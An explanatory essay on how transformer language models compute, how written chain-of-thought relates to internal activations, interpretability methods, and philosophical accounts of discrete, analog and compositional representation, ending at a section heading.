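# Discrete and continuous representation in neural networks, and how written reasoning relates to activations

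## How a language model moves between vectors and words

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It consists of layers of fairly simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, until the predictions improve. Text enters and leaves the network as tokens, which are words and pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Inside, the network calculates with vectors, which are lists of numbers. These numbers can change by very small amounts, but a token can only be replaced by another token from the vocabulary.

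This arrangement raises two questions. Does a trained network handle concepts, such as France or being a capital city, as discrete items or as positions in a continuous space? And how does the reasoning a model writes before it answers relate to the vectors that produced it? Answering both requires the distinction philosophers make between the state that does the representing (the vehicle) and what it represents (the content).

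### One prompt through the network

This section uses the prompt "The capital of France is" as an example, with realistic dimensions taken from gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists these dimensions. The model is no longer recent, but it is a transformer, like most language models.

The model's vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, and the network holds a table with a row of 2,880 numbers for each one. Suppose each of the five words in the prompt is one token. The network fetches the five matching rows, which are the embedding vectors. At this point the vector for "France" is the same as it would be in any other sentence.

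Each position in the prompt now has its own vector, and each layer adds to it. After any layer, the vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers pass results to one another through it. The 2,880 numbers at one position after one layer are an example of an activation.

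gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, and each makes two additions. In slightly simplified form:

x_mid = x + Attention(x, vectors at earlier positions)

x_new = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each layer of this model has 64 attention heads, which run in parallel. At the last position, "is", a head multiplies the vector by a learned matrix to get a shorter vector, the query. Two other learned matrices turn the vector at each position up to and including "is" into a key and a value. The head scores each position by taking the dot product of the query and that position's key (the sum of the products of their matching entries), then dividing by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight.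 It then adds this sum to the stream at "is". If "France" receives most of the weight, the sum consists mostly of information from the "France" position. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out a common reading of this block: the first matrix detects patterns in the stream, and the second contains what to add when a pattern turns up. A pattern that combines "capital" with "France" might, for instance, add something that favours "Paris". (gpt-oss has 128 alternative blocks at each layer and runs four of them for any given token.)

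### From the last vector to a word, and round again

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at "is" to predict the next token. A second table, the unembedding, also holds one vector of 2,880 numbers for each of the 201,088 tokens. The model takes the dot product of the final activation with each of these vectors to get a score, or logit, for every token. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

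A toy version with two numbers per vector and a single layer shows the whole calculation. Let the embedding of "is" be (0.5, −0.5). Attention adds (1, 1) and the feed-forward block adds (0.5, 0.5), so the stream ends at (2, 1). Let three tokens have these unembedding vectors:

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1) | 3 | 84.4% |
| Lyon | (0, 1) | 1 | 11.4% |
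| banana | (1, −2) | 0 | 4.2% |

Softmax raises e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total. Here e³ is about 20.1, e¹ is about 2.7 and e⁰ is 1, and dividing these by the total gives the last column.

The program that runs the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Before applying softmax, it divides the logits by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the percentages stay as they are; at 0.7, "Paris" rises to 93.4 percent and "banana" falls to 1.3 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the highest-scoring token approaches 100 percent.

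If the draw gives "Paris", the program appends it to the text, fetches its embedding, and runs the network again for the sixth position. The program generates text by repeating this loop until the model produces a token that marks the end. The next input is "Paris" rather than the vector (2, 1), and a final vector of (2.2, 0.8) could have produced the same token.

Each position in the text is computed without using anything that comes after it, so the keys and values for "The capital of France is" stay the same when "Paris" is added. The software therefore stores them in a key-value cache and computes only the new position. In gpt-oss-120b, which shares keys and values among groups of attention heads, the cache holds 1,024 numbers per layer for each token, or 36,864 across all layers. The next step can use these stored keys and values as well as the new word, though everything in the cache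 is computed from the text so far and the model's weights.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from all this that a model *only* predicts tokens. The task that shaped a network doesn't fully describe what the network does to perform it, and later training usually adds other tasks.

### Reasoning in writing

A slightly harder question for the model is how many letters are in the name of the capital of France. The model could answer immediately, or it could first write "The capital of France is Paris. Paris is spelled P, a, r, i, s. That makes five" and then give the answer, 5. The text before the answer is called a chain of thought. The term refers only to this text, not to the computation inside the network. The model generates the chain one token at a time through the same loop, and the chain's opening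 words are the earlier prompt, which the model now writes itself.

At first, users got models to write out their reasoning by putting worked examples in the prompt or adding a line such as "Let's think step by step". Developers now train models to write long chains of reasoning without being asked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such method in detail. The company trained its first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from a model that had only learned to continue text. Each prompt included an instruction to put the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. The model wrote 16 complete responses to each question in mathematics, coding or logic. A simple program then rewarded each response based only on whether the final answer was right and whether the markers were in place.

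The training method, reinforcement learning, then makes the better responses more likely. It compares each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format and four have the right answer, so the accuracy rewards are four ones and twelve zeros. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433, which gives each correct response an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens in correct responses more probable and those in wrong responses less probable, within limits that keep any single change small. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group gives no training signal. The reward depends on the format and the final answer, not on whether the reasoning is sound. Responses grew longer over thousands of updates, although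 the reward did not depend on length.

The resulting chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To train DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore started with thousands of readable examples and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. Smaller models can learn to write such chains by imitation. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned several on about 800,000 samples from this pipeline.

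OpenAI, by contrast, put no direct optimisation pressure on the chain of thought in gpt-oss, so that developers could monitor it for misbehaviour. Reinforcement learning on answers still changes the chain indirectly. The gpt-oss models write their chains in a separate channel from the reply, and the user can set the length to low, medium or high. On competition mathematics, the smaller of the two models averages more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem.

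The model chooses each token from a list of 201,088, so a token can carry at most about 17.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of the list's length). It makes that choice using a vector of 2,880 numbers. At 16 bits each, these take up 46,080 bits of memory, though this measures storage rather than how much information the network uses. Computers also round numbers, so even the vectors are not strictly continuous.

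If a network's concepts are separate items and many of them have a matching word, a written step could correspond quite closely to an internal one. If the concepts are positions in a continuous space, the written step has to approximate them with the nearest available wording. But knowing which kind of concepts a network has doesn't establish how faithful its chain of thought is, meaning how far the text reports the factors and steps that produced the answer. Only comparing the text with the computation can establish that. A network with separate concepts could still write a chain that leaves out the ones it relied on, and an approximate account may be perfectly adequate for counting the letters in "Paris".

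### Three ways of studying the vectors

A neuron is one of the numbers that a layer computes. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not, as Bau (2024) explains in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*. Researchers looking for concepts therefore treat all the numbers in a layer together, as one point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They investigate that space in three main ways.

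A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off an activation. To test whether the vector at "is" contains the country, a researcher collects activations from many prompts about France and many about Germany, and fits a rule such as "France if w · x + b is above zero". The researcher then tests the rule on prompts not used in the fitting. High accuracy means that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. A powerful probe may also learn the task itself rather than find the answer in the vector, so Ferrando and colleagues recommend baselines such as a second probe with randomised labels. Probing is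 also limited to the properties that the researcher thought to label.

Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires a causal intervention, which means changing something in the model and seeing whether the output changes. The simplest kind, ablation, deletes an activation or sets it to zero. Activation patching is more precise, and Millière and Buckner explain it with the same capital cities. Researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and save the activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", which should give "Berlin". Finally, they run the Germany prompt again, but replace one activation with its saved counterpart from the France run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information the model uses to choose the city.

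What that something is remains open, because the patch replaced the whole vector. A narrower version swaps only the part that lies along one direction u, a vector of length one:

h_new = h − (h · u)u + (h_saved · u)u

If u = (1, 0), the current activation is (2, 1) and the saved one is (−1, 3), the result is (−1, 1). The first number comes from the saved activation, and the second stays the same. Interventions can also mislead. Zeroing an activation or replacing it with a mismatched one may put the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Other components sometimes compensate for a damaged one, which makes the damaged one look less important than it was.

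Researchers can apply the same logic to text by changing "Paris" to "Rome" in the written chain and letting the model continue. If it answers 4, that means the later steps depended on the written word. An answer of 5 suggests that the model reached it another way, perhaps directly from the question.

Both of these methods start from a hypothesis about what to look for. The third tries to do without one, by learning a dictionary of directions from the activations themselves. The idea behind it is that a concept corresponds to a feature direction, and that a network can hold more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular, an arrangement known as superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that attempts to recover the list. It rebuilds an activation z as

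z ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ

where b is a constant vector, the d's are learned directions, more numerous than the dimensions of z, and the h's are strengths that cannot fall below zero. Training penalises two things, the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to exactly zero. For the vector at "is", a researcher would hope to find a handful of active entries, one of which is active whenever a text concerns France.

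Such an entry is only a candidate for a direction the model uses, and it takes an intervention to show that the model does use it. The entry's label is a human judgement about the texts that activate it. The reconstruction also leaves a remainder, which may matter. A deeper limitation is that the method returns a list of separate directions whatever it is given. If a network stored some quantity as a position along a curve, the autoencoder would still divide that curve into separate entries, so the list is poor evidence that the network itself works with separate items.

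## What makes a representation discrete or continuous

The claim that a network's concepts are discrete could be about the network's internal states, what those states represent, or the differences between states that later layers respond to. Philosophers call these the vehicle, content and format of a representation. A representation can be discrete in one of these respects and continuous in another.

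### Vehicle, content and format

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, often use the word "feature" for both vehicles and contents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (Williams, 2024) gives examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) write that features "are connected by weights", which makes a feature part of the network. But they also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where a feature is something the network recognises. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in a paper on superposition, mostly use the word for things in the input, but also for directions and "multidimensional manifolds" inside the model.

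*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two senses raise separate research questions. One is which contents a language model has, for instance whether it represents causal facts about the world or only how words are distributed in text. The other is which vehicles carry those contents, such as single neurons or directions across many neurons. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. For example, a network could represent temperature, which varies continuously, using ten separate states.

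A vehicle consists only of the physical properties to which a system or its reader is sensitive. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo illustrate this in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* with a paper map, where the printed shapes and colours are part of the vehicle but the type of paper is not.

A case from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp illustrates the need for a third term, format. Female baboons live in ranked families, and each family has its own internal ranking. The baboons keep track of both rankings, and they seem surprised when researchers play recordings of a low-ranking animal challenging a higher-ranking one. Even if we knew the content (who outranks whom) and the vehicles (certain patterns of neural activity), we still wouldn't know whether the animals have something like a list of sentences or something like a family tree. If one baboon rises in rank, a list needs a separate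 correction for every pair she belongs to, whereas moving one branch of a tree changes all her relations at once. A tree would also explain why baboons handle this task so well without showing the more general abilities a language-like system would give them.

Format, then, is how the vehicles are structured and which of their differences the computation uses. (Whether vectors can have parts, as sentences do, is a separate question about format.)

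### Four combinations

Vehicles and contents can each be discrete or continuous:

| | Discrete contents | Continuous contents |
|---|---|---|
| **Discrete vehicles** | One lantern if an army comes by land, two if by sea | A thermometer whose column moves in one-degree steps |
| **Continuous vehicles** | A neuron's firing rate that stands for a number of objects | An ordinary liquid thermometer |

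In an analog representation, a magnitude of the vehicle rises and falls with what it represents. This can happen in all four cells, so we can't simply label the top-left cell digital and the bottom-right cell analog. The neuron is analog because it fires faster for more objects, even though objects come in whole numbers. The stepped thermometer is analog too. *The Structure of Analog Representation* (Lee, Myers and Rabin, 2022) describes a map that uses 100 shades of red for 100 population densities. The map belongs in the same cell as the lanterns, and it is analog because a darker shade always means a denser population.

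A representation can fail to be analog even if both it and what it represents are continuous. If a mapmaker randomly matched a continuous range of shades to a continuous range of densities, readers couldn't judge the density of an area by how dark its shade was.

### Density, contents and magnitudes

The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed in 1968 that a system is analog when its vehicles and its contents are both dense, meaning that between any two vehicles, or any two contents, there is always a third. This definition misclassifies both of the maps just described, because it excludes the orderly map with 100 shades and admits the random one with infinitely many.

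Lee and colleagues still see some truth in the proposal. Nobody can tell exactly which shade they are looking at when there is always another between any two. On the random map, mistaking a shade for its close neighbour could change the reading from 670 people per square kilometre to 11, while on an orderly map the same mistake would hardly matter. A dense system therefore has to be orderly to be readable, which explains why density and analog representation so often go together.

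In 1991, John Haugeland sorted formats by the kind of content they carry. As Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo summarise it, logical representations have contents that stand on their own, iconic ones have contents tied to their relations with other contents, and distributed ones have contents linked by similarity or by patterns of stimulus and response. A digital clock and a clock with hands represent the same times of day in different formats, which is a difficulty for any account of this type.

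David Lewis's account of 1971 concerns magnitudes, which are properties that come in greater and lesser amounts. Christopher Peacocke later put the general idea in a phrase: "representation of magnitudes, by magnitudes". Corey Maley has developed Lewis's account into a more exact definition. In *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* (2026), he gives these conditions for R to be an analog representation of a quantity Q with resolution r:

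- R has some property P, and the amount of P specifies the amount of Q.
- The amount of P is a monotonic function of the amount of Q, and this function is a homomorphism from Q to P.
- A rise or fall in P reflects a rise or fall in Q, but a rise or fall in Q shows up in P only if it is larger than r.

A monotonic function never reverses direction: as Q rises, P may stay level for a while, but it doesn't rise in one place and fall in another. A homomorphism is a map from one set to another that preserves a relation among the elements. If m(a) is the height of the column at temperature a, the map preserves order when

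a ≤ b implies m(a) ≤ m(b)

Several temperatures may map to the same height. An isomorphism is stricter because it must also pair the elements of the two sets one to one, with none left over.

The relation has to be the natural order of the magnitudes, because homomorphisms would be very easy to find if we could invent any relation we liked. Maley imagines a thermometer that shows 0 °C as 12 cm, 1 °C as 44 cm and 2 °C as 5 cm. We could invent a relation in which 12 cm comes before 44 cm and 44 cm comes before 5 cm, and the map would preserve it, but nobody would call the result an analog thermometer.

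### A thermometer that moves in steps

Maley's main example is a thermometer for temperatures from 0 to 100 °C, whose column height can only be a whole number of centimetres from 0 to 100. If the thermometer always rounds down, the column stands at 14 cm at both 14.2 °C and 14.9 °C, and at 15 cm at 15.1 °C.

When the temperature rises from 14.2 to 14.9 °C, the column doesn't move. The thermometer would therefore fail a condition that used < in place of ≤, as Maley writes it at one point in the 2026 paper. It satisfies the weaker condition in his earlier *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts* (2023). The inference from column height to temperature is strict, since a taller column always means a higher temperature. This thermometer's resolution of one degree guarantees that a change of a full degree or more will always move the column, but a smaller change can also move it, such as one from 14.9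 to 15.1 °C.

An isomorphism is impossible here because the thermometer has 101 heights and there are infinitely many temperatures. We could restore the one-to-one pairing by saying that the thermometer represents 101 bands of temperature. Maley considers this acceptable, but he wants to allow instruments with different resolutions to represent the same thing. A watch hand that ticks once a second has 60 positions in a minute and a millisecond stopwatch has 60,000, but both represent time, and the steps are features of the instruments.

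A thermometer with a column that rises in whole-degree steps gives the same information as one with a digital display of whole degrees, if both round down. But a column of 34 cm is taller than one of 33 cm, while the display "34" is not a larger amount of anything than "33". The column is analog because its height increases with the temperature, even though it does so in discrete steps, so a representation doesn't have to be continuous to be analog.

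Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020) imagine a series of spring scales that move in steps of one gram, two grams, and so on up to 100 kilograms. With a limited range, the last scale only detects whether an object weighs at least 100 kilograms. They conclude that every detector is a very coarse graded representation. Maley agrees about only some detectors. A supermarket conveyor belt might stop because a sensor measures the distance to the nearest item and finds it below a threshold. An engineer could make that sensor report ten distances instead of two. Another belt might stop because an item breaks a beam of light, and in that design the beam is either broken or not. A neuron that researchers have recorded only as on or off could be like either sensor. To find out which, they would need to look for a magnitude behind the two readings.

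### The rule from vehicles to contents

Lee and colleagues think that its interpretation function, which maps each vehicle to its content, makes a representation analog. For example, a spy might tap out a message in Morse code on a desk, and a geologist might tap to describe the pattern of a seismic wave. The taps could be identical, but the spy's are symbolic and the geologist's are analog.

Lee and colleagues think that listing which vehicle goes with which content isn't enough to determine whether a representation is analog. Suppose a second mapmaker assigns densities to shades one by one and, by luck, exactly matches the earlier map with 100 shades. They count only the first map as analog, because only its densities were assigned by a rule that darker means denser.

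They also make being analog a matter of degree. They measure "mirroring" by removing vehicles and contents until the rest of the system is isomorphic under its own rule, then comparing the size of what remains with the size of the original:

mirroring = size of largest isomorphic part / size of whole system

If the two darkest of the 100 shades have swapped places, removing one shade and one density puts the rest in order, so the score is 99/100. Another measure, "purity", is how much the system relies on order. Suppose ten letters stand for ten cities, and each letter comes in three sizes for three levels of population. The sizes are ordered but the choice of letter is arbitrary, so purity is 3/(3 + 10), or about 0.23. The third measure, "mass", is the number of ordered levels, which is 3 in this system and 1,000 in a heat map with 1,000 ordered colours.

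This account covers some cases that are difficult for a theory of magnitudes. Hues resemble one another to different degrees, but red isn't a greater amount of hue than green. A photograph that represents hues with hues still seems analog. The days of the week also don't differ in magnitude, since they run in a circle.

But nobody wrote down a rule for a trained network, so it is unclear what would make only one of two networks analog if both paired the same activations with the same contents. Shea (2023), in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, suggests looking at the mechanism that uses the representation. A honeybee's dance has more waggles when nectar is farther away, and one mechanism in the watching bees turns any number of waggles into a flight distance. Even if bees had never found nectar at 400 metres, the mechanism would correctly handle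 a dance for that distance. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for eagles, snakes and leopards, and no similarity between the calls helps a monkey work out what a fourth call would mean.

Shea calls the bee's system *organised*, because one systematic function covers the whole family of vehicles and gives similar vehicles similar contents. The monkeys' system is *nominal*. Organised families have the advantage of being easy to calculate with. Suppose two neurons each fire at ten spikes per second for every object they represent, and a third neuron adds their rates. Rates of 20 and 30 give 50, so two objects and three objects make five. If noise turns the 50 into 52, the answer is still close to five. With an arbitrary code, the same noise could turn five into any other number.

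### Format as a set of constraints

Most of these examples are instruments, maps and signals that people or animals read. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo doubt that categories drawn from such public representations fit the inside of a brain or an artificial network. They instead define format by the *computational profile* of the vehicles. This profile consists of inner constraints on the values each vehicle can take and outer constraints that vehicles place on one another.

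Representational vehicles have been compared to the movable parts of an action figure. An inner constraint governs how a single part can move, such as whether an arm turns smoothly or clicks between fixed positions. An outer constraint links parts, so that moving one leg also moves the other. Attention weights in a transformer have both kinds of constraint. Each weight lies between zero and one, and the weights sum to one, so raising one means lowering others.

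Their longer example is place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular location. A cell for one place tends to activate the cells for places nearby, but neighbouring cells don't stand for neighbouring places. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo therefore describe the format as an array of vehicles that each take one of several firing levels and that raise or lower the probabilities of one another's levels. Printed maps don't have this format, although people often call place cells a map. The array description makes it less surprising that the same system seems to handle "distances" between abstract concepts.

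This account allows for many formats, and two layers of one network could have different ones. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo accept this, though they also say that a useful theory mustn't divide formats too finely. Their account does focus on which changes in a vehicle affect the computation, and researchers can investigate that.

### Does finite precision make every network discrete?

Computers round numbers, so a 16-bit entry in an activation has at most 65,536 possible values. This seems to make every representation in such a network discrete, leaving nothing to discover.

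The objection is right about the vehicles in the strict mathematical sense, but it doesn't settle their format. The voltages in a computer's circuits vary continuously, so by similar reasoning the computer would be a continuous machine. We call it digital because, as Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo note, its later components respond only to whether a voltage falls in the range for 0 or the range for 1. If the differences that components respond to determine the format of the circuit, they should also determine the format of the network that runs on it.

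In 8-bit binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so every bit is different. But if the next step of the network multiplies the two numbers by a weight of 0.01, the results are 1.27 and 1.28. In this calculation, the two numbers are neighbouring amounts, much like neighbouring heights on the stepped thermometer. Finite precision means that rounding can erase very small differences between amounts, but even a very coarse resolution needn't turn them into symbols. For example, a vector with 2,880 entries, each either on or off, could still represent a quantity by how many entries were on, with 2,881 possible levels.

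For the same reason, an activation made of finely graded numbers can still work as a symbol, so the fine grading alone doesn't make the representation continuous. Shea considers a network layer whose activations fall into ten clusters, and illustrates it with a picture from a network that sorts images of clothing. If later processing responds only to which cluster an activation is in, its exact position makes no difference. The cluster then fits a definition that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton gave in 2015, on which all that matters about a symbol is whether it is the same as another symbol or different. Choosing a token works this way when the temperature is close to zero, since slightly different final vectors all give "Paris".

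A representation can also be mixed. Later layers might use the cluster an activation falls in to determine what kind of object is in the picture, and the activation's position within that cluster to determine how large the object is. The activation would then be symbolic for kind and analog for size.

### Several formats in one language model

*Formats of representation in large language models* (Mallory) argues that a language model probably has several vehicles and several formats of representation. It also distinguishes the content stored in a network's weights from the content of the activations that pass through it. Some ways of turning text into tokens are purely nominal, so if the numbers for "Paris" and "Lyon" are close together on the vocabulary list, their closeness carries no information about the cities. Directions in the model's vector space can also carry content, as can the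 relations that attention heads calculate between activations at different positions.

Mallory also distinguishes the dimensions along which a medium can vary from those that affect the operations using it. The latter belong to the format. Suppose a toy attention head takes activations of two numbers and forms its query by multiplying the first number by 3 and ignoring the second. The activations (2, 1) and (2, 5) both give a query of 6, because the query uses only one of the medium's two dimensions. Another component might use only the second number and so treat the same two activations as quite different. Counting an activation's dimensions therefore doesn't reveal its format.

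He and Maley disagree about *structural representation*. Philosophers usually explain it with maps, where the distance between two points represents the distance between two places. Maley argues that structural representation is analog representation with more dimensions. In a black-and-white photograph, the grey level at each point rises and falls with the light in the scene, and the arrangement of the points preserves the arrangement of what they depict. The photograph therefore preserves several orders, while the thermometer preserves only one. Maley makes the same argument about place cells and about the part of the visual cortex where neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field.

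Mallory had defined both analog and structural representation with a partial isomorphism, a one-to-one pairing that need not include every element. He now accepts Maley's case for homomorphism, which lets several elements share one counterpart. But he still distinguishes the two kinds, because he thinks vehicles can have an analog arrangement without any structural representation if nothing uses the relations between them. In the bee's dance, for example, more waggles mean a greater distance. But according to Shea, the watching bees respond to each dance separately and never compare two, so the relation between dances doesn't represent anything.

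An attention head compares vehicles when it scores a query from one position against a key from another. Mallory contrasts this with older recurrent networks, which compress earlier input into a single vector and have no operation that compares the vectors of different words. He thinks this comparison helps explain why attention makes transformers so expressive. Learned matrices first select what the head compares, though, so the score isn't a plain distance between two activations.

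Maley would treat the comparison as part of the computation, not as part of what defines the representation. He points out that a simple wind gauge and a complicated bombsight can both represent wind speed with an analog magnitude, although the bombsight does much more with it. He also says that the choice of name isn't very important. Mallory's distinction still seems worth keeping in research on networks, because it calls for additional evidence. Besides showing that activations lie in an orderly arrangement, researchers would have to show that some operation compares two of them and that the output depends on the comparison.

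### Three tests

These accounts suggest three tests for a trained network. Suppose a researcher uses prompts about freezing and boiling water to find a direction u in a model's activations that separates cold from hot.

*Do intermediate vehicle states occur?* The researcher runs many ordinary prompts and records h · u, the position of each activation h along the direction. Values spread across the whole range suggest a finely graded vehicle. If the values gather in a few clumps, the vehicle can still be analog, since the stepped thermometer is analog but has no heights between 14 and 15 cm. With five clumps, the researcher can still check whether they are in order. With only two, as with the detectors on the conveyor belts, the researcher needs more evidence.

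If a representation is continuous, points between the extremes should have intermediate meanings. Prompts about lukewarm water should fall between the extremes, and prompts about warm water should fall between lukewarm and boiling. But a middle position could also mean that the model is uncertain whether the water is hot or cold, so the researcher should include prompts that don't mention the temperature. If these have the same position along u as the lukewarm prompts, that position doesn't distinguish a moderate temperature from an unknown one. Some contents have no intermediates, so a point halfway between the activations for France and Germany doesn't represent an intermediate country.

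Testing whether later processing responds by degrees requires a causal intervention. The researcher moves the activation along u in small steps, within the range that ordinary prompts produce, and measures how the model's output changes. The choice of measure matters because probabilities can look a little like a switch even when the logits change evenly. Suppose the model is choosing between the tokens "hot" and "cold", and the logit for "hot" minus the logit for "cold" is −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 at five successive steps. Softmax then gives "hot" probabilities of 1.8, 11.9, 50, 88.1 and 98.2 percent. A real switch would appear as a jump in the logit difference, with little change on either side.

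The same activation can represent one content discretely and another continuously. Shea describes a possible network in which separate regions of activation space stand for individual people, and the regions are ordered by how dominant each person seems. Moving an activation within a region wouldn't change who it represents, so the network would respond only to whether the person is the same or different. If later layers also used the order of the regions, they would respond to dominance by degrees.

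## Whether vectors can have parts like a sentence

The sentence "Ann helps Bo" is made of separate words, and anyone who understands it can rearrange them into "Bo helps Ann". But none of the numbers in a vector has to mean "Ann". If vectors can't have meaningful parts, it is hard to see how a network could keep track of who helped whom. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued about this since the 1980s, when many psychologists began using neural networks as models of the mind, an approach called connectionism.

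### The argument from systematicity

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, makes the best-known case against connectionism. It compares networks with what it calls Classical models, which work like conventional computers. In a Classical model, complex representations contain simpler ones, called constituents, and the meaning of the whole depends on the constituents and their arrangement. The model's operations also depend on this arrangement, so one rule can turn any expression of the form "P and Q" into "P", whether P is a single letter or a long formula.

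Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine two machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes "A and B" on a tape, and this expression contains an "A" that the machine's rule can copy. The other machine is a network in which activity in a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". No part of the "A and B" node means A. The labels are only for human readers, so swapping them wouldn't change how the network runs. Spreading each node across a hundred neurons wouldn't by itself create meaningful parts, because the individual neurons might still have no meaning.

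Fodor and Pylyshyn think human thought needs constituents because it is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think some thoughts can also think certain others. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English by memorising a huge phrase book could know one of these sentences and not the other, but this never happens with real speakers. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect animal thought to be systematic too. They think it unlikely that any species can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but can't learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger than the square.

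Constituents explain this pattern because both thoughts use the same parts. The explanation fails if a network has one feature for "John as the one who loves" and an unrelated feature for "John as the one who is loved", because having either feature would give no reason to expect the other.

The argument has three premises:

1. Thought is systematic.
2. Systematicity requires representations with separable constituents, and processing that responds to them.
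3. A network either lacks such constituents or has them only because it implements a symbol system.

If all three are true, a network either fails to explain thought or merely shows how a brain could run a Classical program.

Critics have denied each of these premises. According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some connectionists rejected premise 1, dismissing the supposed regularities as spurious. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, rejected the assumption behind premise 3 because connectionists had already made many attempts to build structured representations into networks. Paul Smolensky built such representations too, but he mainly disputes premise 2. The constituents in his representations can overlap in the same set of numbers, so they aren't separable the way words are.

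### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), treats a structure as a set of roles and the fillers that occupy them. In "Ann helps Bo", Ann fills the role of helper and Bo fills the role of person helped. (The verb could fill a third role, which this example leaves out.) Adding the vectors for Ann and Bo would give the same total for "Bo helps Ann". Smolensky therefore multiplies each filler f by a vector r for its role and then adds the products:

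S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the results in a grid. Let Ann be (2, 1) and Bo be (−1, 2), and let the roles be (1, 0) for the helper and (0, 1) for the person helped:

| | Ann ⊗ (1, 0) | Bo ⊗ (0, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2, 0 | 0, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Bottom row | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 2 |

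To find the helper, we take the dot product of each row of the sum with the helper role, (1, 0). This gives (2, 1), which is Ann. Using (0, 1) instead gives (−1, 2), which is Bo. "Bo helps Ann" uses the same vectors, but its grid has the rows (−1, 2) and (2, 1). A network that builds its representations this way therefore has all the vectors it needs for one sentence if it has those for the other.

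Recovery is exact here because the roles are perpendicular. Suppose the role of person helped is (0.6, 0.8) instead, which still has a length of one. The rows of the sum are now (1.4, −0.8) and (2.2, 1.6), and reading out the helper role gives:

(1.4, 2.2) = Ann + 0.6 × Bo

The 0.6 is the dot product of the two roles. In general, reading out a role returns its filler plus a share of every other filler, proportional to the overlap between their roles.

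A later step could still identify the helper by taking the dot product of this result with each name's vector. Ann scores 5 and Bo scores 3, up from 0 when the roles were perpendicular, so the network would still correctly pick Ann. If Bo also filled another role with the same overlap, his score would rise to 6 and the network would pick him instead.

Reading out with a different vector can remove the error. The vector (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), so it cancels Bo's contribution and returns exactly (2, 1). *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Penn's lecture slides on Smolensky's method, gives two conditions that each allow exact recovery. Either the roles are perpendicular and have length one, or they are linearly independent, meaning that no role is a weighted sum of the others.

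A vector space has room for only as many independent roles as it has dimensions. A network with more roles than dimensions has to mix some of them, much as it does when it stores concepts in superposition. *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (Smolensky, 1987) describes the representation as saturating gracefully when structures grow.

Tensor products also take up a lot of space. If each filler were as wide as gpt-oss-120b's residual stream, which has 2,880 numbers, ten roles would need a grid of 28,800 numbers. If that grid became a filler in a larger sentence, such as "Cy knows that Ann helps Bo", the total would multiply again. A transformer that used this method would have to compress the result or spread it over several positions.

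### Whether recoverable parts do anything

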